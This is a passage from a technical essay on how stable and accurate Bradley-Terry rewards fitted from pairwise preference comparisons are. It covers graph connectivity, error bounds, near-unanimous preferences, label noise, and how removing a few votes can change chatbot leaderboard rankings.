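While effective resistance describes one pair at a time, the spectral gap, λ₂, describes the whole graph. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of H (the smallest is always zero, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged), and it measures the curvature of the loss in the flattest direction other than that common shift. In the chain, that direction raises the rewards at one end and lowers them at the other, with a gentle slope in between. Moving along it barely worsens the fit, because annotators compare only neighbours, whose rewards change by nearly the same amount.

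The condition number of the equations H Δr = Δs is the largest eigenvalue divided by λ₂. It is 1 when annotators compare all pairs equally often, about 40 for a chain of ten items and about 4,000 for a chain of a hundred. The problem becomes more ill-conditioned as the chain grows, much as differentiation does on a finer grid, but it is never ill-posed in the strict sense because the comparisons link all the items.

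The gap λ₂ and the effective resistances constrain each other. Han and colleagues give the standard bounds, which place the largest resistance in a graph of n items between 1/(nλ₂) and 2/λ₂. These bounds differ by a factor of 2n, so they are loose when n is large. Suppose two large groups of items are joined by a single pair that annotators compared ten times. The resistance across that link is 0.4 however many items each group has. But λ₂ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, because an error at the link shifts a whole group, and the total error grows with the size of the group. A developer who cares about one particular difference in reward will learn more from its resistance, while λ₂ is more informative about all the rewards together.

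### What the graph implies for accuracy

The calculations so far are approximations for small changes, but statisticians have also proved bounds on the actual error of the fitted rewards. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee when the true rewards lie within a fixed range. The paper measures error as the sum of the items' squared errors.

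They proved that with maximum likelihood, the average squared error per item is at most a constant divided by the spectral gap. The constant depends on the range of the rewards, and without a limit on that range no method can guarantee anything. They also proved that no design can reduce the total squared error below the order of n²/N. Comparing all pairs achieves this order, as do the star and the expander, a sparse graph in which each item is compared with only a few others but no large group is weakly connected to the rest. For the chain, the ring and the two groups with one link, the total is between the orders of n³/N and n⁴/N.

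Under the linear formula, comparing n evenly matched items in a chain gives (n + 1)/3 times the total squared error of comparing all pairs. A chain of 100 items therefore needs about 34 times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy, while a star needs about twice as many.

Shah and colleagues also show that if we measure error only on the pairs annotators compared, weighting each pair by how often they compared it, the squared error is of the order of n/N for every connected graph. By this measure, a chain is as good as any other design. It places neighbours accurately relative to each other, but the small errors between neighbours add up when we compare items far apart. So a developer who tests a reward on held-out comparisons of the same kinds of pairs won't detect a poor design.

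The researchers also tried five designs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each of three experiments, 140 workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between American cities. These questions have right answers, so the errors could be measured. Comparing all pairs gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest, as the theory predicts. The experiments support the theory about graphs, but people's choices between chatbot answers may depart further from the model.

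The range for the chain, from n³/N to n⁴/N, is wide because Shah and colleagues' upper and lower bounds don't match. They conjectured that the total error is proportional to the sum of 1/λ over the non-zero eigenvalues of the Laplacian, which equals the sum of the effective resistances between all pairs, divided by n. For the chain, that would give n³/N. *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee and Courtade) confirmed one direction of the conjecture by proving stronger lower bounds. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) instead studied the relative error of the items' strengths (e raised to the reward). When annotators compare each chosen pair many times, this error scales with the square root of the graph's resistance. The paper gives a method that achieves this scaling and proves that no method can improve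 on it by more than logarithmic factors.

### A bound for every pair

A small total error can still hide a large error in a few rewards. In October 2026, Han and colleagues published a bound that covers each pair separately. With probability at least 1 − 1/n², the error in the fitted difference between items i and j is at most

C · ( √(Rᵢⱼ ln n) + (ln n)²/λ₂ )

for all pairs at once, where Rᵢⱼ is the effective resistance between the two items. C depends on the range of the true rewards but not on the graph.

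The first term is the pair's sampling error from the linear formula, multiplied by √(ln n) so that the bound holds for all pairs at once. The second term covers what the linear formula leaves out, and it is the same for all pairs. Han and colleagues separate the two by applying the linear formula once, starting from the true reward, and then bounding the distance between the result and the actual best fit.

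They show with an example that the second term can't simply be dropped. Annotators compare each of two "hub" items m times with each of n − 2 other items, but never with each other. With thousands of other items, there are thousands of routes between the hubs, so the effective resistance between them is tiny. The true rewards are ln 2 and −ln 2 for the hubs and 0 for everything else. The error in the fitted difference between the hubs is then approximately

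3Z/√((n − 2)m) + 3/(4m),

where Z is a standard normal random number. The first part shrinks as the number of items grows, but the second doesn't. Each ordinary item has only 2m comparisons, so its reward is noisy, and because the Bradley-Terry curve bends, these errors don't quite cancel. With 2,048 items and 50 comparisons per pair, or more than 200,000 comparisons in total, the random part has a standard deviation of 0.009 and the systematic part is 0.015. In simulations, the two parts contributed equally at about 200 comparisons per pair.

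Comparing some items much more often than others can make confidence intervals too narrow. In a simulation with 8,192 items, Han and colleagues gave 20 items many more comparisons than the rest. The average error in the differences among those 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but their 95% confidence intervals shrank even faster, so they contained the true difference much less often than 95% of the time.

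Earlier bounds on the largest error placed heavier restrictions on the graph. Some assumed that every pair was equally likely to be in the data. A 2022 bound grew worse as the ratio between the largest and smallest number of comparisons per item increased. Others, from 2023 and 2024, needed further conditions that are hard to check or very demanding. For the two-hub design, one of these theorems requires m to be at least of order n⁴(ln n)², and n⁴ alone is 100 million for 100 items. Han and colleagues only need m to grow faster than (ln n)². They also drop the limits on imbalance, so their result can be used for the unbalanced graphs that real data produce.

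They illustrate this with men's professional tennis from 1980 to 2024. Their graph has 1,076 players and 124,005 matches, with 21 to 1,503 matches per player. They kept the real schedule but simulated the results from a Bradley-Terry model, so they knew the true rewards. The standard errors given by effective resistance ranged from 0.095 to 0.638. For nine pairs, including four whose players never faced each other, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between 93.6% and 96.4% of the time. The error omitted by the linear formula was at most about a tenth of the standard error for these pairs. This is far less than the second term of the bound allows for, because that term covers the worst case and this schedule is well connected.

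The analysis still requires the Bradley-Terry model to be correct, the true rewards to stay within a fixed range, and the comparison results to be independent once the pairs are chosen. Fang and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis also treats the choice of pairs as unrelated to the items' strengths. A knockout tournament breaks that assumption because winners go on to play other winners.

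The most restrictive condition for language models is that λ₂ must grow faster than (ln n)². λ₂ can't be much larger than the number of comparisons for the least-compared item, so every item needs many comparisons. For 200,000 responses, (ln n)² is about 150, whereas a typical response in reward-model training appears in one comparison. The theorem suits a leaderboard of chatbots, but for individual responses we need a version based on shared features.

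### Rewards built on features

The linear formula carries over directly. For a reward r = w · φ with feature differences zᵢ, the curvature matrix is

H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ,

and flipping comparison i moves the weights by approximately H⁻¹zᵢ, towards the new winner. Separate rewards for each item are a special case in which every item has its own feature, so that zᵢ contains a 1 for one item, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. H is then the graph Laplacian again.

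With shared features, stability depends on how the compared responses differ. Suppose annotators make 1,000 comparisons of evenly matched answers. The two answers differ in length by one unit in every pair, but only ten pairs have code in one answer and not the other, and the longer answer has the code in five of those. The curvature is 1,000/4 = 250 for the weight on length and 10/4 = 2.5 for the weight on code, so the standard errors are 0.06 and 0.63. Flipping the label of one of the ten code pairs moves the weight on code by 0.4, the same as a flip on the single link between two groups. It also shifts the reward of every answer with code by 0.4 relative to every answer without it, including answers that no annotator has seen.

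The weak direction can be a combination of features. Suppose answers vary in length and politeness, and the politer answer is almost always the longer one, so that the differences in length and politeness have a correlation of 0.99. A thousand evenly matched comparisons then determine the sum of the two features' weights with a standard error of 0.06, but the difference between the weights only with a standard error of 0.89. This is the case of the two nearly parallel lines again. The fitted reward will be reliable for long, polite answers but not for short, polite ones.

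The feature-difference covariance matrix, Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ, summarises how much the compared responses differ in each direction. Its smallest eigenvalue, 0.01 in both examples, is the average squared difference along the direction in which they differ least.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the fitted weights in terms of this matrix. Let v be the difference between the fitted and the true weights, d the number of features and μ any positive number. With probability at least 1 − δ,

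√( vᵀ(Σ + μI)v ) ≤ C · √( (d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²N) + μB² ),

where I is the identity matrix, B is a limit on the length of the weight vector, and C is a constant.

If the comparisons vary in every direction, we can set μ to zero, which makes the left-hand side easy to interpret. The quantity vᵀΣv is the average of (v · zᵢ)² over the comparisons, so its square root is the typical error in the reward difference between two compared responses. This bound is the counterpart of the result by Shah and colleagues that holds for every connected graph. It shrinks as 1/√N however unevenly the comparisons cover the features, because it measures error only on the kinds of differences that the comparisons contain.

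To bound the error in other directions, we have to divide the bound by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue. With an eigenvalue of 0.01, the error in the worst direction can be ten times the bound. If the compared answers never differ in whether they contain code, the eigenvalue is zero and we need a positive μ to get any bound at all. Even then, the error in the weight on code can be as large as C times B, whatever μ we choose and however many comparisons we collect. We already knew that both weight vectors were no longer than B, so the comparisons add nothing to what we know about the weight on code.

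The constant γ represents the least informative comparison that the assumptions allow. If no feature vector is longer than L, Zhu and colleagues set

γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)),

which equals p(1 − p) for two responses whose rewards differ by LB. When LB is 1, γ is about 0.2, and when LB is 5, it is about 0.007. Because γ is squared in the bound, the second case needs about 875 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Even this may be optimistic. Rewards between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB, and a later theorem in the same paper, on rankings of several responses, does use 2LB. In another way γ is pessimistic, since it treats every comparison as if it were as lopsided as the most lopsided one allowed. The bound is therefore a better guide to how error scales with the data than to its actual size.

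Poorly covered directions matter most when someone uses the reward to pick the best response. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which the option with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many comparisons there are. This happens because an option that rarely appears in the data can have the highest fitted reward through error alone. To correct for this, they subtract a penalty from each option's estimate, which is larger when the data cover that option poorly. In the same problem, the loss then shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons.

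The theory also suggests which pair to compare next. Zhu and colleagues propose comparing the pair whose feature difference u has the largest value of uᵀ(Σ + μI)⁻¹u, which is the pair that past comparisons cover worst. For separate items, this is essentially the pair with the highest effective resistance. In the code example, the developer would ask for comparisons between answers with code and answers without it.

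A developer who can't choose the pairs needs more data to compensate for a weak direction. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) analyses pairs drawn at random from items with normally distributed features. Its guarantee requires a number of comparisons inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance. If that eigenvalue is 0.01 instead of 1, the guarantee requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

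These results assume that the features are fixed, but developers usually train the whole network. Zhu and colleagues extended their bound to such nonlinear rewards, but part of the extended bound doesn't shrink as data accumulate. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes that part. It replaces each comparison's feature difference with a gradient, which measures how much the predicted reward difference changes when each of the network's weights changes slightly. The error shrinks to zero if the smallest eigenvalue of the gradients' covariance is above zero and some conditions on smoothness and the size of the weights hold.

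Large networks can't meet that condition. N comparisons supply only N gradients, so if the network has more than N weights, the gradients always leave some direction uncovered and the smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero. A reward model with billions of weights and 100,000 comparisons far exceeds this limit.

Such networks can still work well. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite a network with 5.9 million weights that other researchers trained on comparisons among just 80 images. Eighty images form only 3,160 pairs, so the data left almost every direction in the space of weights undetermined. Yet the network scored 0.92 on new images, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probably because the new images differed from each other in much the same ways as the original 80 did. Judging by the smallest eigenvalue can therefore greatly underestimate how well a network will do on familiar kinds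 of responses.

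## Why are near-unanimous preferences hard to turn into stable rewards?

The curvature of the training loss depends on which pairs are compared and how lopsided they are. If one item beats the other with probability p, a comparison between them acts as a resistor with resistance 1/(p(1 − p)). This resistance is 4 when the items are evenly matched and about 101 when one wins 99% of the time, so each comparison of the lopsided pair provides about 1/25 as much information about the size of the reward gap.

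### The slope of the log-odds

Near-unanimous preferences are hard to turn into stable rewards because the function that converts a win probability p into a reward gap, ln(p/(1 − p)), gets steeper as p approaches 1. Its slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5, about 11 at 0.9, 101 at 0.99 and 1,001 at 0.999. Mistaking a 50% win rate for 51% therefore changes the gap by 0.04, while mistaking 99% for 98% changes it by 0.7, and mistaking 99% for 99.9% changes it by 2.3.

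Suppose A has won 99 of 100 comparisons with B, which gives an estimated reward gap of 4.6. Reversing one of A's wins lowers the gap to 3.9. Reversing B's only win makes the record 100–0, and then no finite gap is the best fit. If the record is 50–50, reversing one comparison in either direction moves the gap by only 0.04.

Sampling noise grows in the same way. If A's true win rate is 99%, a hundred comparisons give an estimated reward difference with a standard error of about 1, and A has a 37% chance of winning all of them, which would make the estimate infinite. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 2,500 comparisons, compared with only a hundred for an evenly matched pair.

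The problem is only ill-conditioned as long as the win rate p is below 1. But the slope of the reward gap as a function of p grows without limit as p approaches 1, so no single condition number covers every possible win rate.

An error in a large reward gap between A and B hardly changes the predicted result for that pair, but it matters when someone uses the same rewards to compare A with something else.

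### How errors reach pairs that nobody compared

Ziwei Xu and Mohan Kankanhalli work this out in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. The gap between items i and j is the gap between i and k plus the gap between k and j, so under the Bradley-Terry model two win probabilities determine a third:

p(i over j) = 1 / (1 + [(1 − p(i over k)) (1 − p(k over j))] / [p(i over k) p(k over j)]).

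If i beats j with probability p, the odds of i beating j are p/(1 − p). These odds equal the odds of i beating k times the odds of k beating j.

In their example, i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time. Both i and j are thus far better than k, and nobody has compared them with each other. The odds of i beating j are 99 × (0.02/0.98) ≈ 2, or a probability of 67%. Now suppose two developers train models on this dataset, and each model's figure for i over k is off by 1%, so that one model learns 0.9999 and the other 0.9801. Both learn 0.02 for k over j. Their predictions for i over j are then:

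- with 0.9999, odds of 9,999 × (0.02/0.98) ≈ 204, or a probability of 0.995
- with 0.9801, odds of 49.25 × (0.02/0.98) ≈ 1.005, or a probability of 0.50

Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the first prediction, and 0.95 when they return to the example later, but their formula gives 0.995, so they understate the effect. The two models were trained on the same data, but one predicts that people almost certainly prefer i to j, and the other predicts indifference.

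They call p(i over j) "M-sensitive" to p(i over k) wherever its derivative is larger than M in absolute value. The derivative works out as

p(i over j)(1 − p(i over j)) / [p(i over k)(1 − p(i over k))],

which is about 22 in the example. It is large when the result for the compared pair is nearly certain and the result for the uncompared pair is not. For M above 1, this happens in two regions. In one of them, p(k over j) is below 1/(1 + M) and p(i over k) is above a threshold near 1, so k is much worse than both other items. In the other, k is much better than both. With p(k over j) = 0.02 and M = 20, the threshold for p(i over k) is 0.988.

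The two regions together cover an area of

½ ln((M − 1)/(M + 1)) + (1/(2√M)) ln((√M + 1)/(√M − 1))

in the unit square of possible values for the two probabilities. That is 7.4% of the square for M = 2, 1.2% for M = 5 and 0.3% for M = 10. These shares treat every combination of probabilities as equally likely, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. If strong preferences are common in a dataset, it will occur more often.

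Changing the choice curve wouldn't remove the problem. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that sensitivity can be arbitrarily large for any smooth, symmetric, increasing curve that runs from 0 to 1, because such a curve has to flatten at its ends. With normally distributed choice noise, a win rate of 99% can amplify an error by up to 15 times, compared with 25 times under Bradley-Terry.

The same arithmetic matters when choosing which opponent to compare a response with. Suppose two responses have rewards of 5 and 6. Against a response with a reward of 0, they win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Against one with a reward of 5, they win 50% and 73%. Measuring the difference between their rewards with the same precision takes about 60 times as many comparisons against the weaker opponent.

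Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, found this problem in online RLHF, where developers collect new comparisons while the model trains. Some algorithms always compare the current model's answer with one from a weaker model, such as the starting model. Eventually the current model wins nearly every time, even when its answer is far from the best possible. All the earlier guarantees for online algorithms required a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Their own algorithm periodically replaces the opponent with a more recent version of the model, and the number of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially. The proof relies on avoiding the flat end of the curve. If an answer's reward is at most 1 above its opponent's, a small shortfall in its win rate, relative to the best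 answer's, guarantees a fairly small shortfall in reward.

### Rankings of several items

Xu and Kankanhalli extend their analysis to the Plackett-Luce model, which gives probabilities for rankings of K items. In this model, a person ranks items by picking the best one, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking an item is proportional to e raised to its reward. With two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

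For rankings of three or more items, they measure how one ranking's probability depends on another's. The M-sensitive region has an area of β²/(6αM²), where α is above 1 and β is between 0 and 1. For M = 10, this is less than 0.17% of the square, about half the Bradley-Terry figure. They conclude that longer rankings may make preference models more robust, though they cost more to collect.

Rankings and single comparisons aren't quite equivalent here. Three items have six possible rankings, whose probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of any one ranking can usually vary less than the probability of winning a single comparison. The result doesn't show that rewards fitted to rankings are more accurate.

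### Strong preferences in trained models

To test whether language models show the same sensitivity, Xu and Kankanhalli generated datasets of questions about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, one animal beat a second in 99% of their comparisons. The second beat a third at a rate that varied across datasets from 0 to 100%, in steps of five percentage points. No sample compared the first animal with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO, using three random seeds, and then asked each model 200 times which of two animals it preferred.

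The learned preference between the first and third animals swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. A different model, Zephyr-7B-alpha, behaved similarly. When the first animal beat the second only half the time, the swing became gradual, as the formula predicts. But some sharp changes fell outside the M-sensitive regions, perhaps because of biases in the models or difficulties in training. The steps were also too coarse to test the formula closely, because it predicts that the first animal's win rate against the third jumps from 0 to 84% within the first five-point step.

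Xu and Kankanhalli also ran two published reward models on 8,552 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model gave the annotator's chosen response a win probability of at least 99% in 21% of the pairs. A smaller model from OpenAssistant did so in only 2%. They take this as evidence that strong preferences are not uncommon, but these probabilities are only the models' estimates of people's preferences. The Nvidia model gave one response a win probability of at least 90% in 4,916 pairs, and in 31% of those the annotator had chosen the other response. If the model's probabilities were accurate, that share would be under 10%. Either many labels are wrong or many of the model's large reward gaps are exaggerated.

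One of Xu and Kankanhalli's examples shows how such a gap can hide an error. When a user asked about poisoning someone, the Nvidia model gave a probability of 0.9993 that a reply asking why the user wanted to know was better than a long, harmful reply. When they added a sentence expressing reluctance to answer, the probability fell to 0.982. But against a shorter harmful reply, the same addition lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.44, so the model ranked the harmful reply higher.

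The added sentence lowered the reward by about 3.3, a large change. The probability in the comparison with the long reply barely changed, because both the old and new values lie on the flat part of the curve. Training on that comparison would also do little to correct the drop, since its contribution to the log-likelihood only changes from −0.0007 to −0.018.

### The "condition number" of a ranking problem

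Theorists usually avoid the flat part of the curve by assuming that rewards lie within a limited range. This keeps win probabilities away from 0 and 1, which is the reason *Semiparametric plug-in estimation, sup-norm risk bounds, marginal optimization, and inference* (2025) gives for the assumption. The constant γ in the bound by Zhu and colleagues depends on the same assumption, and recent work such as *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (2026) still makes it.

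Ranking theory has its own name for the width of this range. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, define the "condition number" as

κ = w_max/w_min,

where an item's strength w is e raised to its reward. So κ is the odds with which the strongest item beats the weakest, and a reward range of 4.6 gives a κ of about 100.

This is related to the condition number of the equations H Δr = Δs, but that number also depends on the comparison graph. The weight p(1 − p) of a comparison is ¼ for an even pair and κ/(1 + κ)² for the most lopsided pair, a ratio of (1 + κ)²/(4κ), or roughly κ/4 when κ is large. Even a well-connected graph can therefore have weak links where the pairs are lopsided.

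Chen, Fan and colleagues analyse two methods, maximum likelihood with a penalty on large rewards and a spectral method. The spectral method estimates each item's strength from the share of time a walker would spend there if it moved between items, stepping more often towards those that win. For randomly chosen pairs, the bound on the largest error in the strengths, relative to the largest strength, grows in proportion to κ for the spectral method and κ² for penalised maximum likelihood. The number of comparisons that guarantees the correct top K items grows as κ² for the spectral method and κ⁴ for penalised maximum likelihood. Widening the reward range by 0.69 doubles κ, which multiplies these numbers of comparisons by 4 and 16 respectively.

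These are upper bounds, so the real deterioration may be milder. The paper leaves open the best possible dependence on κ, but it proves a lower bound for every method. This bound depends on the average of p(1 − p) between the items at the cut-off and all the others. If the items at the cut-off win or lose 99% of their comparisons with nearly everything else, the lower bound is about 25 times as high as when all items are nearly even.

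### Random label flips

Suppose each recorded winner has the same probability ε of being wrong, whatever the pair. An item that people prefer with probability p then wins in the record with probability

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

As long as ε is below one half, the recorded preference rate is above 50% exactly when p is, so the order of every pair can be recovered with enough data, but the gap between their rewards shrinks. With ε = 0.05, a 99% preference is recorded as 94.1%, and its log-odds fall from 4.6 to 2.8. Even a unanimous preference is recorded as only 95%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.9.

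Annotators' mistakes may instead depend on how close the two responses are. In the simulations in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, a label is correct with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the size of the reward gap and β is the annotation quality. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same kind of noise with a "temperature" T, which divides every reward gap. Doubling T turns a 90% preference into a 75% one. The table compares this noise with random flips.

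| True win rate | True gap | Gap after 5% random flips | Gap after doubling the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.77 | 2.30 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.93 | 3.45 |

A higher temperature shrinks all the gaps by the same factor, so the choices still follow the Bradley-Terry model and only the unit of reward changes. Random flips shrink large gaps by a larger factor than small ones, so no set of rewards fits the resulting choices exactly. Suppose A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2. If 5% of choices are flipped at random, each of those gaps appears to be 1.68, but the gap between A and C appears to be 2.65 rather than their sum, 3.36. As with the cycle of A, B and C, the fitted rewards then depend on how often each pair is compared.

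If we know ε, we can undo the flips by computing p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where q is the recorded win rate. But this correction is unstable for strong preferences. In the earlier example, where the recorded win rate is 94.1%, the corrected gap is 4.6 with the right ε of 5% and 5.4 with an ε of 5.5%. With an ε of 6%, the corrected probability is above 1, so no reward fits.

Label flips can be more common in one direction than the other. For example, annotators might overlook a better first answer 8% of the time and a better second answer 2% of the time. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that if the preferred answer is equally likely to be in either position, such noise gives the same average training loss as symmetric noise at the average of the two rates, here 5%. The result doesn't cover mistakes that depend on the content of the answers,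 such as a tendency to miss factual errors.

Im and Li (2025) study how well the order survives noise in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They analyse a family of training methods that includes DPO, and they limit the number of training steps, as developers often do. They assume that the features of the examples cluster around two directions, with opposite answers preferred in each cluster. If the clusters are well separated and there are enough examples, the trained model orders almost all new pairs correctly until ε comes close to one half. The guarantee stops holding at some distance below one half, and that distance shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of examples.

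Im and Li measure only whether the preferred answer gets the higher implicit reward, so a model can score perfectly even if all its reward gaps are too small. They cite concerns that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise. If 25% of the labels were flipped at random, even a unanimous preference would have an apparent gap of only 1.1, and a true gap of 1 would appear as 0.47.

Noise also raises the amount of data needed. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) bounds how far a model trained with a noise-corrected version of DPO falls short of the best one. The bound is proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√n), where ε is the probability that a label is flipped and n is the number of comparisons. At a flip rate of 25%, the same guarantee therefore takes four times as many comparisons as with clean labels.

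### Why larger margins can still make learning easier

Pukdee and colleagues find that larger margins, meaning larger true reward gaps, make preferences easier to learn. The apparent conflict with the results above comes from how they measure accuracy, which is the share of test pairs that the fitted reward puts in the right order. When the true gap is 5, the fitted gap can be off by 4 without reversing the order, but when the true gap is 0.1, an error of 0.2 can reverse it.

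Ranking two items and estimating the reward gap between them can require very different amounts of data. If people prefer one item 55% of the time, it takes about 270 comparisons for the majority to favour that item with 95% confidence, but only about 100 to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.2. If people prefer it 99% of the time, a single comparison gives the right order with 99% probability, but estimating the gap with the same standard error takes about 2,500.

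The bounds that Pukdee and colleagues prove reflect both effects. Their guarantee for accuracy is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least k, minus a term proportional to 1/k², so larger margins help. Their bound on the average squared error of the reward gaps, however, contains a factor of

1/[σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B))],

where B is the largest absolute reward that the model can assign. This is the slope of the log-odds at the largest possible gap. It is 9.5 when B is 1 and 57 when B is 2.

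The accuracy guarantee subtracts a term that contains the same factor. If we double all the rewards, so that B goes from 1 to 2, the larger margins divide that term by 4, but the steeper slope multiplies it by 6. So even the guarantee for the order doesn't improve indefinitely as margins grow.

Pukdee and colleagues' experiment on margins used 16 items with rewards between −1 and 1, so no item won more than 88% of its comparisons with another. Spacing the rewards evenly while keeping their order raised the smallest gap to 0.125. This improved accuracy over the original rewards, especially with few comparisons and among the pairs that had been closest. The experiment shows that separating near-ties helps, but it doesn't test what happens when a 90% preference becomes a 99.9% one.

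Their results on real datasets suggest that learned reward margins can be much larger than a model's accuracy in ordering responses would justify. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets and tested all the models on the same pairs, which a stronger reward model had labelled. The average learned margins ranged from 8.8 to 11.3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 8.8 means the higher-scoring response wins more than 99.98% of the time, yet the models ordered only 74% to 82% of the test pairs correctly.

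## Can a handful of comparisons decide the result?

When comparisons are plentiful and well connected, altering one label barely changes the fitted rewards. A few labels can still determine a particular conclusion, such as which item ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes one would have to remove from a chatbot leaderboard to change the top of its ranking, choosing the votes whose removal would have the largest effect.

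### Finding the votes that matter most

Trying every possible set of votes is hopeless. The main dataset, from the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, has 57,477 votes, and there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 57 of them. Huang and colleagues therefore adapted an approximation that Broderick, Giordano and Meager had introduced in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) to test findings in economics. For a leader A and a challenger B, it has four steps:

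1. Fit the Bradley-Terry rewards to all the votes.
2. Give every vote an influence score, which estimates how much A's lead over B depends on that vote.
3. Select the votes whose removal would shrink the lead most, and add up their estimated effects.
4. If the total exceeds the lead, remove those votes, fit the rewards again and see whether B really comes out ahead.

The influence score comes from the linear formula Δr ≈ H⁻¹Δs. A vote's influence on A's lead is

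(e_A − e_B)ᵀ H⁻¹ z (y − p),

where H is the curvature matrix and z is the feature difference between the first and second models in the vote. The outcome y is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, p is its predicted chance of winning, and e_A − e_B picks out the difference between A's and B's rewards. (Huang and colleagues print an extra factor of p(1 − p), apparently by mistake.)

The factor y − p gives upsets a large influence. If B has an 80% chance of beating a weak model, removing a loss to that model has four times the effect of removing a win against it.

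To test whether the top five models would change, for example, the researchers repeat the procedure for pairs with one model in the top five and one outside it, starting with the closest pairs. They can check about 50,000 votes on a personal computer in under three minutes.

### How few votes it took

The table gives the smallest set the method found for each dataset. "AI judge" means a language model chose the better answer. The researchers included basketball and tennis results to see whether the fragility was limited to chatbots.

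| Dataset | Comparisons | Removed to change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.0035% |
| NBA basketball, 50 teams | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (chatbots with web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
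| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis, ten players | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Rankings based on human and AI judgements were about equally fragile. On Chatbot Arena, changing which model ranked first required removing 2 comparisons with human votes and 9 with an AI judge. The corresponding numbers were 29 and 24 for the top 3, 3 and 9 for the top 5, 1 and 1 for the top 10, and 1 and 2 for the top 20. On MT-bench, the rankings based on human judgements were harder to change.

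Huang and colleagues think MT-bench's ranking is probably harder to change because its questions were carefully written and most of its human judges were graduate students. They didn't test that explanation separately, and MT-bench's leader also had a wider margin. In the first version of the paper, which left out ties, MT-bench's leader won 63% of its direct comparisons with the runner-up, against 55% for Chatbot Arena's leader. The margin affects how many votes must be removed to change first place. When the researchers deleted every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model, that number rose from 2 to 38. When they deleted the models in second to fifth place, it rose to 63.

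The percentages make the rankings look more fragile than they are, because most of the votes compare models other than the top two. The Chatbot Arena dataset covers 64 models, so a typical model took part in about 1,800 comparisons. Two votes are about 0.1% of those, which is still a very small share, but 30 times the one in the table.

### The two decisive votes

In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a much weaker model. One user asked how to package Python classes so that others could install them, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b, which ranked 22nd and whose answer broke off in the middle of a word. The other, a computer science student, asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. This user preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th, in which many of the ideas had no particular connection to C++. Without these two losses, GPT-4-0125-preview overtakes GPT-4-1106-preview.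 (The paper is inconsistent about which of the two started in first place, but removing a model's losses can only help that model.)

Huang and colleagues gave both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which judged that a typical user would easily see that GPT-4's answer was better. In *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, an MIT News article from February 2026, Broderick suggests that the users may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

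The influence of the two votes isn't evidence that they are mistakes, though they may well be. Under the Bradley-Terry model, strong models sometimes lose, and the method tends to select these upsets because they change the fit most. The fit also doesn't depend on what the answers contain, so any other loss to the same two models would have had the same influence. If GPT-4-0125-preview lost to them more than once, several sets of votes are equally decisive.

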